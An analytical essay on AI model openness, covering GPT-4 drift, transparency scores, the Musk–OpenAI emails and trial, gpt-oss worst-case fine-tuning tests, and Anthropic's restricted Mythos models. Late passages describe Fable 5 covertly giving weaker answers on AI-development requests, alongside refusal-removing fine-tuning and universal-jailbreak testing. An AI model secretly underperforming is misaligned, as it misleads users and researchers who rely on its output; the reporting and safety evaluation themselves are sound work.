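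The March score of 84% is less impressive than it looks. About 67% of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5, which shows at a glance that they are not prime. A program that rejected only those numbers and called the rest prime would get all the primes right and 67% of the composites, for a score of about 84%. GPT-4 may not have worked like this, but one of its printed answers wrongly gives 4,323 as not divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be largely right about the March model despite its high score.

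The two teams still disagreed about GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues found that its June version got most primes and most composites right, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was guessing "prime". The obvious test is to give it several hundred composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 used in the study, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues published all their questions and the models' answers, so researchers can still learn something by sorting the old answers by last digit. They can't ask new questions, reword the instruction or check whether the model would repeat its answers.

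The distinction between capability and behaviour did little to help people who had built software on GPT-4. A program that needed the model's working as well as its answer stopped getting the working in June, even if GPT-4 could still produce it in principle. Willison doubted that the model had declined and suspected that the novelty had worn off. But he said in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023) that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here". Some OpenAI staff had earlier said that nothing had changed. After the study came out, OpenAI's head of developer relations, Logan Kilpatrick, thanked the researchers and said the company was looking into the reported problems, according to The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March*.

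### The case against closed models as baselines

A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare their own with to show an improvement. BERT had been the usual baseline for language research, partly because anyone could download it. By the spring of 2023, young researchers worried that reviewers would expect them to compare everything with ChatGPT or GPT-4. Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, responded in April with *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers 2023), written with help from nine colleagues, including Sasha Luccioni. She proposed that reviewers should not insist on a comparison with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

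She called a model "open" if people could download it, run it offline and pass it on to others, and if each version came with documented training data. A "reasonably reproducible" model was one whose makers had published enough for somebody to rebuild it. BLOOM qualified, although rebuilding it would take a supercomputer.

Rogers asked what would happen to each common kind of paper if GPT-4 were the baseline. If a team invents a training method and its model beats GPT-4 on some test, the team can't be sure the method made the difference, because GPT-4 may already use that method, may have been trained on more or less data, and may have seen the test questions. The same doubts apply if the team's model loses. GPT-4's score shows only that some unknown mixture of methods and data can do this well.

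Rogers thought new tests would suffer too. A good test is expensive to write and worthwhile only if others can use it for at least a few months, but the maker of a closed model may keep whatever people send it. On 1 March 2023 OpenAI stopped training by default on text sent through its API, but it could still use text it had received earlier, and it used ChatGPT conversations unless people opted out, so one careless colleague could spoil a test for everyone. Rogers also noticed that OpenAI had dropped one public benchmark from the GPT-4 report because of contamination, yet had included scores for a graduate school writing exam whose questions had all been in the training data.

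Researchers who published examples of a closed model's biases also risked making the model look fairer than it was, because the company could correct those examples without fixing the cause. Rogers still wanted people to study commercial systems, but preferred questions that a quick fix could not settle, such as whether users check what a chatbot tells them.

Arthur Spirling, a political scientist at New York University, made a broader appeal in *Nature* in the same month. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he argued that closed models threatened research ethics and reproducibility, because companies would not let others inspect them and could change the data or the business at any time. He wanted scientists to pool money and expertise across countries to build open models, as BigScience had done with BLOOM. Scientists could also use Meta's LLaMA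 and OPT for free, but he did not want science to depend on the company's goodwill.

### What the critics left researchers to use

The obvious reply was that the closed models were better. A few months earlier, Stanford's comparison of 30 models had found that the open ones trailed the best private ones on every main task. A researcher who tested only BLOOM in 2023 would have badly underestimated what language models could do. Rogers advised people to claim only an improvement over the best open system. That is enough for a paper testing whether a method helps, but not for someone who wants to know how soon AI will be able to do a particular job.

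Ignoring closed models would also distort research because most people use them. Eastwood's article from MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, puts their share of usage at about 80%. A study of misinformation or loneliness that used only open models would cover systems that few members of the public had used.

Michaelov and colleagues think that anyone studying how AI affects people should generally use the products that people use, and that a harmful answer from ChatGPT matters even if nobody outside OpenAI can explain it. They also approve of using a closed model to show that something is possible, or to find an answer that others can check. A mathematical proof, for example, can be checked without knowing what the model was trained on.

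Some researchers object to using closed models in studies meant to explain or predict how language models behave, partly because a commercial chatbot is more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the chatbot does arithmetic well, an outsider cannot tell whether the language model or a calculator produced the answers.

The text a closed model returns also leaves out most of what a researcher needs. In one test, a woman who forgot her pillow on a camping trip fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be odd but workable, and water would be impossible. The researcher wants to know which word the model gives a higher probability, but a closed model usually returns only its most probable ending, which may be neither. The original GPT-3 did provide such probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed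 model that still does so for words the researcher chooses.

One of the ten researchers on that paper works for EleutherAI, but the argument does not depend on a preference for open models. The argument goes too far only in suggesting that people may learn nothing from unreliable experiments on closed models. Chen and colleagues could not say exactly what had happened inside the closed models they used, but they showed that a service used by millions could change greatly in three months without explanation. Michaelov and colleagues cite that study themselves.

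A milder version of Rogers's rule became official advice. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language processing conferences, now tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". It also warns them not to assume that scientific questions are worth asking only about the best models. This is better than Rogers's rule because it lets a reviewer object when a team claims to have beaten every existing system without testing the strongest. In 2026 Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other conference or journal in the field with a policy on the subject. The surveys they cite found that research on closed models was common and in many cases growing.

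### Scoring the companies on disclosure

In October 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began to measure how much companies disclosed. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and gives one point for each yes. The questions cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and what happens to it after release.

The standards for each point are fairly precise. In the index's 2024 assessment of GPT-4, for example, a company had to give the size of its training data to one significant figure, and earned nothing for saying that the data came "from the Internet". A company could earn the point on wages by disclosing that it paid the people who prepared its data nothing. The index measures what a company tells the public, so a high score does not mean that the company behaves well.

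| Edition | Average score | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 48 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 49 | 60 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 35 | 31 |

Meta's 54 was the highest score in the first edition, and Fortune's *Major AI models flunk transparency test* (2023) reported that everyone had failed. OpenAI scored well above the average, even though the index was rating GPT-4, the model that had prompted the complaints. It could earn points for its system card and its rules for customers despite earning almost none for its training data. BigScience's BLOOMZ, an open project, came second with 53 because it disclosed how the model was built, but it got no points for disclosing risks, which OpenAI had described for GPT-4.

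The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points in 2024, while OpenAI's rose by one. That edition recorded no new disclosures from OpenAI about GPT-4's training data or computing. The scorers repeatedly quoted the sentence in the GPT-4 technical report that gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, and it accounted for most of the points OpenAI lost in those areas.

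The average score fell in 2025 partly because the Stanford team changed the questions for the first time, making several of them harder, and added four companies, among them China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41, against 40 in the paper, and notes that this was still higher than in 2023. Companies could still answer the new questions if they wanted to, since IBM got the top score on them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on each company's choice, because nothing industry-wide pushes companies towards it or away from it. Mistral, which was known for sharing its weights, fell from 55 to 18.

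*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about their training data, which researchers need to check for contamination, and about the computing used in training. The companies' safety reporting is not thorough either. The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on standard tests of matters such as fairness.

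### Better open weights

Researchers who want to avoid closed models have much better alternatives than they had in 2023. Eastwood reports that new open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and quickly catch up, and that closed models cost users six times as much on average. Companies rent out open models cheaply, and public projects in the United States and Europe let researchers look inside the larger ones for free. This weakens the argument that only closed models are good enough, except for studies of the very latest abilities.

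Scientists have made heavy use of open models. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles collected more than 250 publications whose methods required access to the weights, and compared them with more than 130 that used closed models. The collection shows that a substantial amount of research could not have been done through an API. The counts don't measure which kind of model is more popular, because the team chose the first group for needing weights.

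Downloading a model's weights protects researchers from its retirement and from unannounced changes, but not from contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. Meta publishes the weights of its models and still scored lower than OpenAI in 2025. A researcher who finds that a Meta model does well on bar exams can't check whether it was trained on the questions, the same difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor had with GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues name only a few model families released with their training data, training code and copies saved during training, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

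Spirling had hoped that scientists would build the open models they needed. Instead, companies have supplied most of the strong ones, with OpenAI joining them in 2025. Companies can stop releasing open models at any time, but researchers can keep sharing copies they have saved if the licences allow it.

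## Safety or competition: what OpenAI's documents and later releases show, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, outsiders had to judge its motives from its public statements and conduct. A lawsuit then brought out emails, text messages and sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, first sued the company in February 2024. The Decoder reported that he alleged, among other things, that OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret for commercial reasons and not for safety. Researchers had been objecting since 2020 that OpenAI used safety as a cover for commercial motives.

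### Sutskever's email of January 2016

OpenAI (2024) answered on 5 March with a blog post that quoted some of its emails with Musk. The best-known passage comes from an email that Ilya Sutskever wrote on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the lab's launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has the whole exchange. A sender whose name is redacted had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and had linked to an article on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders.

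Sutskever's reply concerned a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that people have little time to react. He argued that if this could happen, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

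The quotation in the main text of OpenAI's post ends there with an ellipsis. Sutskever's sentence went on to say, in brackets, that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had also posted copies of the emails, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted the whole sentence, so the company was not hiding it. But people who read only the main text learned Sutskever's reason for sharing less later without learning his reason for sharing at first.

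The email is good evidence against one version of the commercial-cover objection, that OpenAI thought up the safety argument once it had something to sell. In January 2016 OpenAI had no product and no investors, and Sutskever was writing privately to people who had no need of a cover story. He did not mention rivals or money. However, his argument was about AI that could run out of control. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people might use it for spam and propaganda. By his own account in 2023, the danger he described in 2016 had not yet arrived when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4.

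### What else the founders wrote about openness

Recruitment comes up repeatedly in the early emails. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted the announcement of the new lab to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. The lab competed for staff with DeepMind, Google's AI company, which could pay far more. Researchers who felt betrayed by OpenAI in 2023 had some reason to, because its founders had recognized that openness would appeal to people like them.

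The founders also discussed safety. In November 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The 2018 Charter was less specific about publishing and did not say who would decide. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Sutskever had written about both safety and recruitment two months earlier, but Brockman's answer mentioned only safety.

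In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, wrote that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be making things worse by doing research openly, because it would help Google "for free". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right. Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter. Its sentence on publishing less cited "safety and security concerns" and no commercial reason.

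The emails don't show that OpenAI left out its real reason. Karpathy was mainly arguing that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, which its leaders refused to do. Brockman wrote the same day that the lab's biggest tool was the "moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI should be seen to provide a public good to researchers and encourage others to stay open by its example. "Security" could also have referred to threats from foreign governments. In July 2017 Musk had told Brockman that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and Brockman agreed.

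The archive adds little on GPT-2. In December 2018, two months before the announcement, Altman told Musk that the lab was making fast progress on language and hoped to generate short stories the next year. He did not mention misuse, though the next passage is blacked out. Most of the emails are to or from Musk, who left the board in February 2018, so they can't show much about how the staff discussed withholding the model.

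### Open models as a weapon

The most damaging document for OpenAI is an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, which came out through the lawsuit and is quoted in Willison (2026). Altman wanted OpenAI to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the image-generation company Stability AI. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

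In 2020 OpenAI defended selling access to GPT-3 partly by saying that it could not take back a published model. Two years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to publish an equivalent model, citing competition from rivals. Publishing one was less dangerous by then because anyone could already download BLOOM. But BLOOM needed a rack of expensive processors, and a model that ran on home computers would have reached many more of the people OpenAI had worried about. The quoted passage is only part of what Altman called extensive discussions, and other people may have raised this danger in them.

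In text messages from 2022, Sutskever and Mira Murati, a senior executive, discussed the same competitor, Stability. Heath (2026) published the messages in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a selection from thousands of pages of unsealed court evidence. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to set standards for the growing number of developers and to keep OpenAI's lead. But she wrote that rushing something out in a couple of weeks because Stability was about to release a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations".

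These messages suggest that a company can keep its best model secret to earn money from it and give away a weaker one to ruin the market for competitors. Either choice may also be the safe one, so neither reveals the motive. This complicates the usual argument that companies publish their weights out of generosity and keep them out of greed.

The financial evidence comes largely from a filing by Musk's lawyers, who naturally chose material that helped him. According to Heath, they say that in November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Microsoft's technology chief described OpenAI's new structure as "a commercial vehicle for monetizing" its intellectual property. They also say that Microsoft halved its planned first investment to $1 billion, hoping to press OpenAI to sell products, and that in 2022 it wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before it committed $10 billion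 more.

This does not explain the GPT-2 decision, since OpenAI published the whole model four months after Microsoft invested. It explains the secrecy around GPT-4 much better, because OpenAI released that model when it needed a product that competitors could not copy. Brockman also testified that when OpenAI was considering a for-profit company, the mission came first for him and reaching a billion dollars was a secondary motivation. But that decision was about how to raise money, not what to publish.

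Some of the testimony concerns whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023, agreed under oath that several incidents had contributed to the decision. Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, and had not disclosed that a test of the model in India had gone ahead without the panel's review. OpenAI had asked the public to trust its judgement about safety while keeping GPT-4's details private, yet McCauley had concluded that she could not rely on what its chief executive told her about safety checks. She had taken a side against Altman, however, and the incidents concern product releases, not the withholding of information.

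### A verdict on dates

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, after Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that he claimed to have given money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. The judge called the evidence for this unclear. Musk's "Yup" in 2016 and his reply of "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him the draft Charter did not help his claim about the open-source condition.

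Much of the trial was about character. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former colleagues, including Sutskever and Murati, and Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). In her closing argument, an OpenAI lawyer asked why Musk had started his own AI company as a for-profit if he believed that only an open-source non-profit should pursue such technology (KTVU, *Live updates*). That was a fair point about Musk, but it has no bearing on why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret.

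On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and never reached the allegations themselves (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)), so the verdict settled nothing about OpenAI's reasons for secrecy. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence.

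### OpenAI publishes weights again

After releasing the last GPT-2 model in November 2019, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for almost six years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step nearly as well as OpenAI's best product, and let anyone download it. Less than two weeks later Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's highest priority. In March he announced that OpenAI would release an open model.

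Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's open model twice in 2025. In June he said the researchers had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. In July, a week before the new date, he said OpenAI needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model, Kimi K2, at almost the same time. Fear of looking weak beside it could also explain the July delay, though OpenAI did publish the safety work it said it was doing.

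On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under an ordinary open-source licence that allows commercial use. The smaller model could run on a good laptop, much as Altman had proposed in 2022.

The main safety test was more serious than anything OpenAI had done before releasing GPT-2. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't make it safe to publish, because anyone with the weights can undo that training. So in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing. For hacking, they used security challenges in which a program has to break into a system.

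The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It added only slightly to the biological capabilities of models that anyone could already download. OpenAI had outside experts review the method and cited the results as one reason for going ahead with the release.

This is the kind of rigorous assessment that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had found missing in 2019. It also imitates what a real abuser would do, as the Middlebury researchers had done with GPT-2. The comparisons are its weakness, because OpenAI set the threshold itself and the second comparison depends on what other companies have already published. If every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI had reasoned in a similar way about the largest GPT-2.

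Researchers mostly welcomed the models, which did well on mathematics and programming for their size, but they had familiar complaints. OpenAI did not publish the training text or the versions of the models from before their final training, which scientists often prefer to study. The models also often gave false answers. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, the larger one did so 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini, a closed model of similar strength. Some users found that the models refused too many harmless requests, possibly because of the safety training.

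### Where the two motives would lead to different decisions

People who fear AI would likely plan to share less as it improves, but so would people who expect to be ahead and want to stay there. To distinguish between these motives, we need cases where safety and profit favor different choices, rather than more documents like the 2016 email.

With the July delay, as with its refusal of some customers for GPT-3, OpenAI gave up something for a stated safety reason. The delay is modest evidence that the concern was real, but a few weeks matter little for a model that a company is giving away.

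Altman's 2022 email is evidence that competition mattered, since it gives a competitive reason for releasing a kind of model that OpenAI had said was safer to keep under its control. The timing of gpt-oss fits the same pattern. Published weights were as hard to recall in 2025 as in 2020, but OpenAI's rivals now had strong open models. These weakened both the safety and the competitive arguments for withholding weights, because another open model added less danger and a closed one gave less protection from competition.

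Private records from the time of a decision would help most. The emails in the archive end in October 2022, five months before GPT-4 came out, so they don't show who put "competitive landscape" and "safety implications" into its technical report or what the staff thought each phrase covered. Any advice from the outsiders OpenAI had planned to consult would also show whether anyone had weighed the dangers of publishing each fact.

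When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it disclosed that training the larger model had taken 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. It had refused to give this sort of figure for GPT-4, and it still did not publish one, although newer models had long overtaken GPT-4. By then GPT-4's figures could hardly have helped an attacker or a competitor, so habit may explain the continued secrecy better than safety or competition, the two reasons OpenAI gave in 2023.

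## How researchers received later claims that a model was too dangerous, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to offer it to the general public. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had all signed the GPT-2 announcement in 2019. OpenAI had eventually published all of GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger then had a reason to doubt Anthropic's warning before looking at its evidence.

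### Who could use Mythos, and when

The danger this time was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

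Journalists and critics soon called the model "too dangerous to release", as they had GPT-2, though the announcement did not use those words. It said that Anthropic's eventual goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that both were the same model underneath. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI programs that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered it and the user got a notice. Mythos 5 had some of these barriers removed.

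| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations | $25 and $125, after free credits |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone who paid | $10 and $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 and $50 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved security and biology organisations | $8 and $40 |

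Three days after the June release, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US government export control directive against them. It later restored access, starting with a set of US organisations for Mythos 5. The directive suggests that officials saw the models as a serious security matter, but it is not evidence of what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same reason for restricting the strongest version that Anthropic gave in April, which is that people could misuse it for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Anthropic lifted only part of the restriction in June, selling most of the model's abilities to the public but reserving its hacking and biology skills for customers it had checked. OpenAI first tried this approach, called structured access, with GPT-3.

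### The evidence in 2019 and in 2026

OpenAI had supported its warning about GPT-2 with text samples and a list of possible abuses. Nobody could say whether a fluent fake article would do harm until somebody used one. Security flaws are easier to check, because the people who maintain a program can run the attack and see whether it works.

Anthropic described three flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of the computer.

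Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many unfixed flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish its description, and anyone can compute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same description in April. This is a clever solution to an old problem, since a lab that warns of a danger usually has to either ask for trust or reveal the dangerous details.

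Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, but outsiders could not check the total. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and that Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of them.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared the GPT-2 and Mythos decisions and argued that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had backed its decision with concrete findings. It also reported a test of how well models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181.

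The case for a delay was also stronger in 2026, because there were many software makers to warn, and a few months' notice gave them something definite to do. With GPT-2 there had been none, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected at the time.

### What the independent testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute got early access to Mythos and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

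The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These figures can support either side of the argument about whether Mythos was a leap. If three of the ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the average was 22, the seven failures must have averaged about 18, which is hardly better than Opus 4.6. But a modest improvement in average skill was enough to produce the first successful attempts, where Opus 4.6 had none, and an attacker who can try again cares most about the attempts that succeed.

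Because the institute's test networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks. It concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Mythos also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial systems.

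A month later, the institute found that a newer version of Mythos had overcome that last limit. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In February the institute had estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, although the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

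A government body ran its own hacking exercises on the model, and the results supported Anthropic's main claim but made it less dramatic. It was a more reliable source than the developer, and OpenAI's critics in 2019 had no comparable evidence.

### "Scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus, who had criticised the secrecy around GPT-4, was among the doubters. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that one of the tests had run with sandboxing, a security barrier, turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He thought the public had been played "to a certain degree", but he accepted the demonstration as proof that regulators and engineers needed to get their house in order.

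His first two objections, about evidence, are reasonable. The institute's results support the first, since its networks were also easier than real ones. The Firefox result and the completed network attack weaken the third.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the Amodeis and Clark had signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the April warning, and that two months later anyone willing to pay could use the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

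Marcus is right about the names and right that Anthropic had a great deal to gain. But his pattern rests on only two cases in seven years, since Scientific American could find no major developer between GPT-2 and Mythos that had judged a model too dangerous for the public. Anthropic had also announced in April that it meant to release such models once it had safeguards. Marcus's joke that the world had not ended proves little, because the public did not have the model in those two months. OpenAI's finding of no serious misuse while it was withholding GPT-2 had the same weakness.

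It is fairer to ask whether the safeguards in June were good enough. Anthropic judged that they were, though it had a strong interest in that conclusion. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing by the public found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first trial, as Anthropic admitted in its announcement. Anthropic thought preventing all such methods was probably impossible, so it hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them.

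The academics Scientific American interviewed were calmer than Anthropic or Marcus. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who had advised two US presidents, said a large fraction of his colleagues considered Mythos "pretty much what was expected". Ciaran Martin of Oxford, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. He compared the institute's test to scoring against the worst goalkeeper in the world.

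Both men considered incentives outside Anthropic. Swire said that security chiefs and companies selling security products have a rational reason to stress the worst case. Martin added that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". Several of Anthropic's partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Neither man denied that Mythos was a significant advance.

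Simon Willison, the programmer who had complained about the closure of Codex, supported Anthropic's decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted in this case. He also had evidence from software developers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had noticed that AI-assisted security reports had suddenly changed from obvious rubbish to something worth reading. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both developers were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts support Swire's colleagues as well as Willison.

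The withholding of GPT-2 seems to have been more a convenient example for doubters than the cause of their doubts. Marcus had criticised language models for years, and his April objections would have been the same if OpenAI had published GPT-2 immediately. Willison also knew the GPT-2 story but believed the warning because he saw other reasons to.

### The hidden limits on AI research

In 2026, AI researchers were angriest about a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, which readers found within hours of the model's release. According to the paragraph, Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The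 company said the policy avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules.

Jeremy Howard, who had defended parts of OpenAI's decision in 2019, wrote that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path". He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, so the most advanced AI would keep improving and power would become more unequal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

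Nathan Lambert, who had praised the GPT-4 system card in 2023, called the policy appalling and Anthropic "anti-science". He wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic trusted only itself with cutting-edge AI research. He wanted it to offer academics and non-profit researchers a version without the limits, as it already did for security teams.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it would make the limits visible. It did not say that it would remove them.

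The secrecy is hard to defend, because a scientist measuring how well Fable could do AI research would have recorded scores that were too low and had no way of knowing. Researchers had complained since 2023 that closed models changed without notice, but this time the developer had planned to mislead them.

The safety argument for the limit is the one Zvi Mowshowitz had made for keeping GPT-4's methods secret, that it slows rival labs. Howard's reply is a good one, since a limit that exempts the leader protects its lead and may not slow the race at all. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, took a sensible position in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. He found the restrictions on hacking and biological weapons well justified, but not the one on building competing models, because the whole field, including Anthropic, had benefited from open research.

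Anthropic also withheld the model's size, design, training data and training methods, as *Behold Mythos!* noted in its list of specifications. OpenAI had caused an uproar by leaving the same details out of the GPT-4 report, but the critics Goldman quoted in June 2026 were complaining instead about what Fable would do for them.

### OpenAI shelves a model of its own

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. In August it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI said it restarted the main training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

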